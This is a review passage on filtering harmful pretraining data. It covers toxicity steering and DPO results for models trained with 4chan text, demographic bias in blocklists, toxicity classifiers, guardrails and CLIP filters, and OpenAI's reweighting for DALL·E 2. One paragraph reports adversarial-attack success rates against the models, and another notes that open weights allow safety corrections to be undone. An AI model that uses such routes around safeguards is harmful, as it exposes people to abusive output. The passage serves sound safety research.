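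### Correcting the models

For steering, Li and colleagues tested three strengths of a method that shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model writes. They used 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the output with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured the loss on ordinary web text to see how much each correction worsened the model's general language modeling. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the model trained on C4 alone, then the result for the model trained with 10% 4chan data.

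| Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
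| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the C4 model before correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. A single instruction in the prompt was enough to make it the less toxic of the two, and did not increase the loss.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest with a 4chan share of 10% and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. With DPO, the best shares were 10% and 15%.

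For comparison, Li and colleagues trained models with the labels from Prabhumoye and colleagues. The model trained with INST labels scored 19.0 on ToxiGen but 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The model trained with 4chan data did better on all three measures when weakly steered.

### How strong is the evidence?

Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores, but it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity. A model that writes badly enough may get a low toxicity score partly because its text has little content of any kind.

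The comparison is fairer when the steered models have similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model gave nearly equal losses, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With gentler steering, it had a modest advantage on RealToxicityPrompts too, reaching a score of about 20 with a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the C4 model. The two tests may differ because Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen. If the steering directions came from those probes, they would suit ToxiGen best.

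The DPO results are more persuasive. On RealToxicityPrompts, the score after DPO was 13.0 with 4chan data and 29.7 without it, at almost the same loss. DPO is also closer to what developers do in practice. Supervised fine-tuning, which is at least as common, gained only about 2 points from the toxic data on either test.

Li and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attacks worked on 80% of requests for the C4 model and 82% for the model trained with 4chan data. With strong steering, they worked on 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the models under strong steering is 15 requests, which could be chance, and that setting damages the model's writing the most.

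Li and colleagues tested the addition of a large amount of 4chan text to the standard C4, which they treat as clean and which had already been filtered with a word blocklist. Their comparison is therefore also not quite between filtering a corpus and leaving it alone. A developer who stopped filtering would get a few per cent of mixed toxic text from news comments, novels and pornography. The team also didn't train another model with the same amount of harmless forum text added, so some of the benefit might come from conversational writing in general. The Reddit control that Wang and colleagues ran makes this less likely for recognition, but they didn't test steering.

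The benefit appears only after correction, so anyone who receives the base model gets the more toxic version. With open weights, a user can leave out the steering or undo the fine-tuning and be left with a model that has learned abusive language thoroughly.

### Would it hold for larger models?

Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger model or on an unfiltered web corpus. The closest evidence on model size concerns facts instead of toxicity. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as that between a country and its capital. They tested whether a linear formula could reproduce how a model gets from one to the other, and counted how often the two names appeared together in the training data.

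The counts predicted the quality of the formula well, with a correlation of 0.82. A model with 7 billion parameters reliably formed a good linear representation once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about 4,000. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern supports the idea that frequent concepts get cleaner representations and suggests that larger models need fewer examples.

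That could undermine the practical advice. For facts, the number of examples seemed to matter, regardless of when in training they appeared. The best model in the 4chan experiment saw roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens that is only 0.1% toxic contains five times as much toxic text. If toxicity works like facts, a large model may form a clear concept of it from whatever a moderate filter misses, and adding more would only make the base model worse. If the share of the data matters more than the count, as results from the tiny network might suggest, the advice could still hold. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount by experiment.

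Methods of correction are also improving for models with ordinary training data. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, steer a model by changing the numerical representation of the prompt, X. They add small random changes U to it, let the model write a completion for each and see how the toxicity score Φ responds. From N such trials, they estimate the direction in which toxicity rises:

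$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here μ sets the size of the random changes. The procedure moves X a short distance in the opposite direction and repeats this at most a few times, stopping once the score falls below 0.5. It doesn't need the model to have a clean internal direction for toxicity. On four pretrained models, including Llama 3.1-8B, it usually gave the best balance between toxicity and fluency when the models wrote with little randomness. However, each step requires several extra completions. The procedure also optimises the toxicity score directly, so it can only be as good as the classifier that produces the score.

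### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would start from web text not filtered for toxicity. Researchers would train one set of models on all of it, a second set with the toxic passages replaced by harmless ones from the same sites, and a third with the toxic passages visible but masked in the loss. They would need several model sizes, up to at least tens of billions of parameters, and more than one run of each. Every model would then go through the same full post-training.

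The comparison should be between models of equal ability. Humans should judge the outputs, because Perspective is about to close and steering can exploit a classifier's mistakes. The test should include harmless writing about minorities and hate that uses no slurs. The researchers would also have to give the weights to people trying to make the models abusive.

If the models trained on everything came out least toxic, and their lead did not shrink with size, Li and colleagues' conclusion would hold for larger models too. If the masked models did just as well, developers could keep the toxic text without training a model to write it. If the models trained with the toxic text replaced matched both, including at recognizing toxic text, developers would have little reason to keep it.

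## Whose writing and images filters remove

A developer who decides to remove harmful data first has to find it, and the tools for finding it make more mistakes on some groups than on others. How much this matters to a group depends on how much of the corpus it supplied to begin with. Suppose a group accounts for a share p of the documents, and a filter removes a fraction r of that group's documents and a fraction R of all documents. The group's new share is

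$$p' = p\,\frac{1-r}{1-R}$$

Suppose a filter removes 5% of the documents in a corpus but 40% of those from one group. If that group supplied 1% of the corpus before filtering, it supplies 0.63% afterward.

### How a classifier learns that "gay" is an insult

Early toxicity classifiers trained on comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced this kind of mistake to the training data, 127,820 comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or not.

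The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the rate was the same in the training set, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{"gay"}) = \frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

A direct count in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives almost the same result. Of the 868 comments in the dataset that contain "gay", 57.4% are toxic, so a classifier trained on them learns to associate the word with abuse.

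The association holds for arguments between Wikipedia editors, but a filter also applies it to news reports, novels and health advice. Welbl and colleagues saw the same tendency in Perspective when they used it on their models' outputs.

### Annotators and dialect

Classifiers also learn the mistakes of the people who label their training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

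They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These figures probably understate the problem, because a tweet counted as inoffensive only if the crowdworkers had found nothing wrong with it. If they had misjudged a harmless tweet and the classifier made the same mistake, its answer was counted as correct.

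Perspective made similar errors at the time. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are no more offensive on average than tweets in another, but they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on this assumption. New crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet. Some workers saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and others were prompted to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

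The tweets were the same each time, so the difference must come from how the workers read them. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as White. A developer who collects labels without context is in effect asking outsiders to judge how members of a community talk to each other.

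### What C4's blocklist removed

Blocklists need no annotators, but the choice of words causes a similar problem. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version built without its blocklist. The list's makers wrote it to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where wrongly blocking a word does little harm.

The blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. It removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This is expected when a single listed word is enough to delete a page, since longer pages have more chances to contain one.

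Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The team also searched for 22 kinds of identity term and found that words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. They read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In that sample, 22% of the documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was material the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed many harmless pages.

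The differences between dialects were larger still:

| Likely dialect of the document | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The 42% may be somewhat too high. The model that assigned the dialects learned them from the vocabulary of tweets. A word such as "ass" is on the blocklist and is also a marker of African American English for such a model, so the model may have classified some pages as African American English because of the same word that got them removed.

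The blocklist also explains only part of the dialect's scarcity. The formula above, applied in reverse to the final share, gives an original share of roughly 0.11%, or about one document in 900. Most of the shortage therefore existed before the blocklist was applied, either because people seldom use the dialect on web pages or because the dialect model seldom detects it there.

Dodge and colleagues advise developers not to use blocklists. They expect models trained on blocklist-filtered data to work poorly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any models to check. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering with classifiers raised the loss most on such text, which supports the prediction.

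### Seven filters on the same pages

Dodge and colleagues examined one list, while Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same five samples from a 2024 web crawl, each containing about 103,000 English pages. They found people's names in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then counted how many mentions of each group every filter would remove. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

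| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
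| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Both word lists and two of the three toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men from the same background. The third classifier, Perspective, removed mentions of women and men nearly equally. The classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus, removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men.

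Part of this gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it is not among the five most common for Western women in the full sample. A developer may be happy to lose those pages. Other removals are harder to explain, because the phrases that most often triggered the slur list included "married to" and "of white".

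The two quality filters instead keep pages that resemble a trusted source, and they removed more mentions of men. They also did little to reduce toxicity. The OpenWebText version kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged.

These percentages look small next to Dodge and colleagues' 42%, and their effect on the overall balance is smaller still. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. Applying the table's rates gives 21.2% after C4's blocklist and 24.7% after the OpenWebText quality filter. Among people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, the shortage of women therefore comes almost entirely from the web itself. The study does not cover unnamed people, words such as "lesbian" or writing in dialect, where the C4 audit found the largest losses.

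### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

A second audit from 2026 fills some of those gaps. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) searched 102,727 pages from the same crawl for names and also for words that denote gender identities and nationalities. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen users' requests to a finished system and its replies. Text about a group can therefore be removed from both the training data and later conversations with the system.

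The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged for each group mentioned. Every sentence counted had already been flagged by at least one of the four filters.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
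| HateBERT classifier | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

C4's blocklist has by far the largest gaps of any filter, and all three guardrails have gaps in the same direction. Of the sentences about women that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 61%. The calculation leaves out harmless sentences that no filter flagged, so the table can't show how often each group's text is removed overall.

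For nationality, C4's blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The 99.3% rate, the most striking result in the audit, may reflect many similar sentences from a few pornographic sites more than how filters treat mentions of Central Americans in general.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that Dolma's classifier flagged describes someone examining a wart by scraping off a little rough skin.

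The 88.5% figure is not the filters' error rate, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases than average. The team also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of losing it, which is a different question from whether it is toxic. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time. Even a much lower figure would mean that many removals serve no clear purpose.

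### Pictures that don't match their captions

Image datasets go through a further filter that its designers never intended as a check for harm. The raw material is pictures from the web with their alt text, the short description that a website supplies for people who can't see the image. Much alt text is useless, so dataset builders use CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both pictures and text into vectors. They measure how well a picture's vector u matches its text's vector v:

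$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Some image-text filters keep a pair only if the similarity between the image and its caption exceeds a threshold. The DataComp project set the threshold to keep the top 30% of 12.8 billion pairs.

Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited this step in *Who's in and who's out?*. They used the pictures, captions and websites to infer the gender, age, religion, sexuality and region of the people involved. The filter was more likely to exclude data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries. Some of these groups were already scarce in the raw data, and the filter reduced their share further, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification". For example, if 20% of a group's pictures pass when 30% pass overall, the group's share of the dataset falls by a third.

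A likely cause is that CLIP gives high scores to pairs that resemble its own training data, which consisted of pictures with English text, so it can score an accurate caption in another language as a bad match. Hong and colleagues point out that the dataset builders chose their thresholds for accuracy on standard image-recognition tests, which show little about whose data the filter removed.

The audit relies on automatic guesses about the people in pictures, and these guesses may be less accurate for some groups. Hong and colleagues found that the pipeline removed ordinary pictures of some groups and also left in large amounts of sexually explicit material that an earlier step was supposed to remove.

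### How filtering DALL·E 2's data removed women

The best-documented case of a developer finding and repairing this kind of damage is DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022. Before training it on hundreds of millions of captioned images, OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual ones.

For each category, the team trained a classifier on a few hundred examples, then improved it in rounds by having people label images it was likely to get wrong. They looked for false alarms among the images it had flagged, and for misses by searching for images similar to harmful ones that earlier versions had overlooked. They then set the thresholds to catch nearly all harmful images and accepted many false alarms, because they could train the model on more data later but would struggle to remove what it had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed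 images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

To test the filters, the team trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less graphic material, as intended. But given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The team couldn't easily count women in hundreds of millions of images, so they counted words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

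That difference seems too small to explain the CEO pictures by itself. If a fifth of the pictures of chief executives had shown women, and the filters had removed 14% of those and 6% of the pictures of men, women would still have made up 18.6% of the remainder. Perhaps the filters removed an especially large share of the pictures of women in business settings, or perhaps the model amplified a modest imbalance. It is hard to tell because OpenAI gives no counts for the generated images.

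### Weighting what the filter left behind

OpenAI kept the filters and reweighted the remaining images. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so the remaining data is two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Doubling the loss on every dog picture restores the balance.

With real images, nobody has a list of every category that the filter has thinned out. Class and group weights need such a list, so OpenAI used a method that doesn't. The team drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image x is

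$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so each one that passes the filter counts four times.

In the pet example, the formula gives the same correction as doubling the weight of dog pictures. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered sample and 1/3 of the filtered one, so a dog picture has a 3/5 chance of being from the unfiltered sample and gets a weight of 1.5. A cat picture has a 3/7 chance and gets a weight of 0.75, half that of a dog picture.

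The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. The filter in the example keeps 37.5% of all the pictures. A very accurate classifier would learn which individual pictures the filter removes. It would then give every remaining picture, cat or dog, the same weight of 0.375, because each is more common in the filtered sample by the same factor, 1/0.375, and the reweighting would have no effect. A weak classifier detects only that dogs in general have become rarer. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could pick up broad categories without reconstructing the filter.

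The team fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, and its images became much more like the unfiltered model's for the prompts that had shown bias. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each differed from the original by only about 1%, and most of the other words the team checked also moved back towards their original frequencies. This is good evidence that the weights corrected the data, because the classifier had used only the images and the team checked the captions. The evidence about the model's behaviour is weaker because it comes from prompts already known to show bias.

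### What the weights can't restore

The weights are designed to reproduce the original dataset, including its bias. The model trained on unfiltered data already generated more men than women as chief executives, and perfect reweighting would return the filtered model to that imbalance. OpenAI acknowledged this and treated the original bias as a separate problem.

Reweighting also cannot restore anything the filter removed completely. If the filter had deleted every picture of a sleeping dog, doubling the weight of the remaining dog pictures could restore the overall share of dogs, but none would be asleep. Pictures of women may have a similar gap, because the remaining ones are those the classifiers scored as least violent or sexual, and they may differ from the removed ones in clothing, setting or age. The remaining pictures that most resemble the removed ones get the highest weights, so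 reweighting could also increase the influence of borderline sexual images of women that the filter only just let through.

Detecting that a group has become rarer also depends on what CLIP can distinguish. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP labelled men as executives or doctors more often than women. If CLIP's features represent a group poorly, the weak classifier may miss the change.

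According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its earlier broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. It did this partly to gain training data and partly to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

The system card doesn't compare models trained with the old and new filters, so the size of the benefit is unknown. By default, DALL·E 3 still tended to draw people who looked White, female and young. An early version also sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts. OpenAI had removed less data, so it had more to correct after training. It used a classifier to check the finished pictures and had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people.

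### Do better classifiers close the gap?

Defenders of filtering can reply that these problems are a reason to build better filters. OpenAI itself predicted that more accurate filters would let it keep more images and might reduce bias further. Some results from makers of toxicity classifiers also support this view.

Dixon and colleagues corrected their classifier by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected identity words. They chose enough passages of each length to bring the share of toxic examples for each word into line with the rest of the data. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all Muslims", and added up how far the false positive rate for each identity term t was from the overall rate:

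$$\sum_{t}\lvert \text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\rvert$$

The total fell by 29%, and the classifier stayed about as accurate on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. Jigsaw used the same approach for Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares two versions of the tool and finds that the later one was less biased against words such as "homosexual" and "gay", though some bias remained. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* weights the existing comments instead of adding data and gets comparable results.

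These methods correct only for words on a list. If annotators mistake a friendly greeting in a dialect they don't know for an insult, the wrong label stays in the data. To fix such labels, developers would need to collect them again from people who know the dialect, or at least tell annotators which dialect they are reading.

A higher threshold also narrows the gap. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, Perspective treated men and women almost equally at a threshold of 0.8. But it flagged only 459 sentences, compared with 2,649 for Dolma's classifier, and removed little more than one in a thousand mentions of any group. Removing so little text limits how unfair a filter can be, but also how much it can clean a corpus. The filters that made Welbl and colleagues' models clearly less toxic used thresholds of 0.2 and below.

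Two audits of Dolma's classifier differ on how unevenly it treats women and men, but both can be right. In the earlier audit, the classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. In the later one, it flagged 25.5% of the sentences about women and 23.5% of those about men, but these are shares of the sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. Suppose the four filters together flag 10% of all sentences about women and 5% of those about men, and Dolma's classifier flags a quarter of those sentences in each group. It would then flag 2.5% of all sentences about women and 1.25% of those about men, a twofold difference. The later audit therefore doesn't show that replacing C4's blocklist with a classifier would remove most of the gap.

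Using a larger model evidently doesn't guarantee even treatment. The guardrails are language models with about eight billion parameters, much larger than the classifiers in most pretraining filters, yet they still flagged sentences about women and transgender people more often. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with C4's blocklist more closely than with any other filter. Some of this agreement may be justified, because the blocklist picks out sentences with sexual words and a good guardrail should flag some of the same sentences.

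The defenders are right about blocklists, which cause the largest gaps in these audits and which developers can stop using. Their case for classifiers is weaker because part of the improvement comes from removing less. A fair test would have people from the affected groups judge a random sample of ordinary pages, then compare each filter's false positive rates between groups at a threshold strict enough to make a model less toxic. None of these audits does all of this.

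Outsiders can't run such a test on most leading models. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports for ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering harmful pretraining data, and many others described it in a sentence or two. Stranisci and colleagues ask developers to publish, with every word list, how often it flags text about each group. For a developer who already runs the filter, this would take little more work than OpenAI's caption count, which took a few minutes.

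## Whether cleaner pretraining data makes the finished system fairer

Trhlik and colleagues lowered the stereotype scores of tiny models by removing toxic sentences from the training data. Those scores describe pretrained models, but most people use a model only after a developer has fine-tuned it or written a prompt for it. Filtering therefore makes a finished system, such as a recruiting tool, fairer only if it reduces bias in the pretrained model and that reduction remains after fine-tuning or prompting.

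*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) calls the idea behind that second condition the bias transfer hypothesis. The hypothesis is that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the systems built on it and cause harm there. A weaker version is that the pretrained model determines most of the downstream harm. If the hypothesis is true, cleaning the pretraining data once benefits every later system. If it is false, filtering for fairness still removes text, much of it about minorities, but makes little difference to job applicants.

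### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with the pronouns removed, and to classify Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless. In the second task, the concern was that the model would label harmless comments that mention any of 50 identity terms as toxic.

For occupations, they measured upstream bias with short sentences such as "she is a surgeon":

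$$U_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

Here p is the probability RoBERTa gives the sentence with occupation y in it, and π is the probability with the occupation hidden, which corrects for one pronoun being more common in general. Their downstream measure was the ratio of true positive rates:

$$R_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}}$$

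For the toxicity task, they had RoBERTa complete sentences about each group and scored how negative the completions were. They compared these scores with how often the fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged comments that mentioned each group.

Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, the researchers added random noise to its word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. They also applied SentDebias, which estimates a "bias direction" and subtracts it from the embeddings. The most drastic change was replacing all the pretrained parameters with random ones, which amounts to skipping pretraining.

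For occupation classification, neither debiasing the pretrained model nor skipping pretraining changed the bias much. SentDebias lowered upstream bias as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, yet the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the pretrained model's. Skipping pretraining removes more data than any filter could, so cleaner pretraining data could hardly have helped here.

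The toxicity task was a partial exception. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Skipping pretraining also cut accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, which would make the classifier useless in practice.

### What predicted the bias

In the unaltered model, upstream and downstream bias were still correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause. The web pages behind RoBERTa and the biographies used for fine-tuning come from the same society, so both associate nurses with women. They tested this with a regression across the different versions of the model:

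$$\log R_y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U_y + \beta_2 s_y + \text{controls}$$

where s is the share of biographies in occupation y that use "she". A 10% rise in that share (percentage points, judging by the form of the equation) went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of true positive rates. Reducing U by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a rise of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction to the one the hypothesis predicts.

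Upstream bias mattered more for toxicity. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with 3.7% more false alarms, and a 10% rise in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was associated with 6.3% more.

Taken literally, the regression implies that raising the share of surgeons who are female in the fine-tuning data by about 42 percentage points would close the surgeon gap. That suggests an easy remedy, which Steed and colleagues tried.

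### Why balancing the fine-tuning data failed too

Researchers deleted biographies until each occupation had equal numbers using "she" and "he". Downstream bias hardly changed, and its pattern correlated at 0.94 with the original. In the toxicity task, they removed comments that mention identity terms. The correlation with the original bias was 0.99 when they removed only the toxic ones and 0.93 when they removed all of them.

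So changing the pretrained model alone or the fine-tuning data alone had little effect. This could happen if either source alone is enough to produce the bias. The toxicity experiment supports this explanation because it includes a classifier with neither source. The table shows how closely each classifier's bias matched that of the ordinary classifier.

| | Fine-tuning data mentions identity terms | All mentions removed |
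|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pretrained classifier labelled a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues think RoBERTa had learned from the web that people use the word as an insult, and that removing it from the fine-tuning comments couldn't undo this. A network with no pretraining could pick up the same bias from even a small number of mentions in the comments. The bias disappeared only when the network had no pretraining and the comments didn't mention the word.

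For occupations, a further reason is that the pronoun count was only a stand-in for the real problem. The classifier never saw the pronouns and relied on proxies for gender such as "mother", and deleting some of the men's biographies doesn't change how the remaining biographies describe women.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested this explanation. They repeated the experiment with BERT, and balancing the pronouns failed again. They then searched BERT's embeddings for common words close to "he" and "she", deleted the top 75 from the biographies and fine-tuned again. The pretrained model's bias fell for every occupation. Deleting identity terms from the toxicity data still helped only when the model had no pretraining, presumably because the pretrained model has learned to associate the identity terms themselves with toxicity.

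Han and colleagues, however, narrowed the gap between men and women by down-sampling the same biographies in much the same way. They left BERT frozen, whereas Steed and colleagues updated the whole network, which may have let it learn subtler substitutes for gender. Example weights can lose their effect in large networks, but that can't explain why balancing failed for Steed and colleagues, who deleted examples instead of weighting them.

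### A debiasing stage that partly carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, came to a more hopeful conclusion. They added a stage between pretraining and the final task. In that stage, RoBERTa learned a task such as detecting hate speech while a penalty discouraged it from relying on identity terms:

$$\ell + \alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2$$

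Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, and φ(w, x) is how much the prediction for text x changes when identity term w is deleted. They then discarded the final classification layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a new dataset with no penalty.

The next table shows results for two hate speech datasets, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. When the final task used Gab, the extra stage used Stormfront, and vice versa. The figures use Dixon and colleagues' measure of how unevenly false alarms fall across identity terms.

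| Training | Gab | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Extra stage, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Extra stage with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty on the final task itself | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Bias fell, but mostly because of the extra stage rather than the penalty, whose own contribution was smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence for the penalty is clearer when the two stages used different halves of the Gab data. In that setup, the bias figure was 17.7 without the penalty and 10.0 with it.

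Results for other biases were mixed. For tweets in African American English, debiasing on one dataset slightly reduced false alarms after fine-tuning on another, but debiasing directly on the final dataset did not help. For linking pronouns to occupations, the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no extra training stage, 10.5 with an ordinary one and 9.3 with a debiased one. The debiasing carried over, but skipping the extra stage gave the smallest gap.

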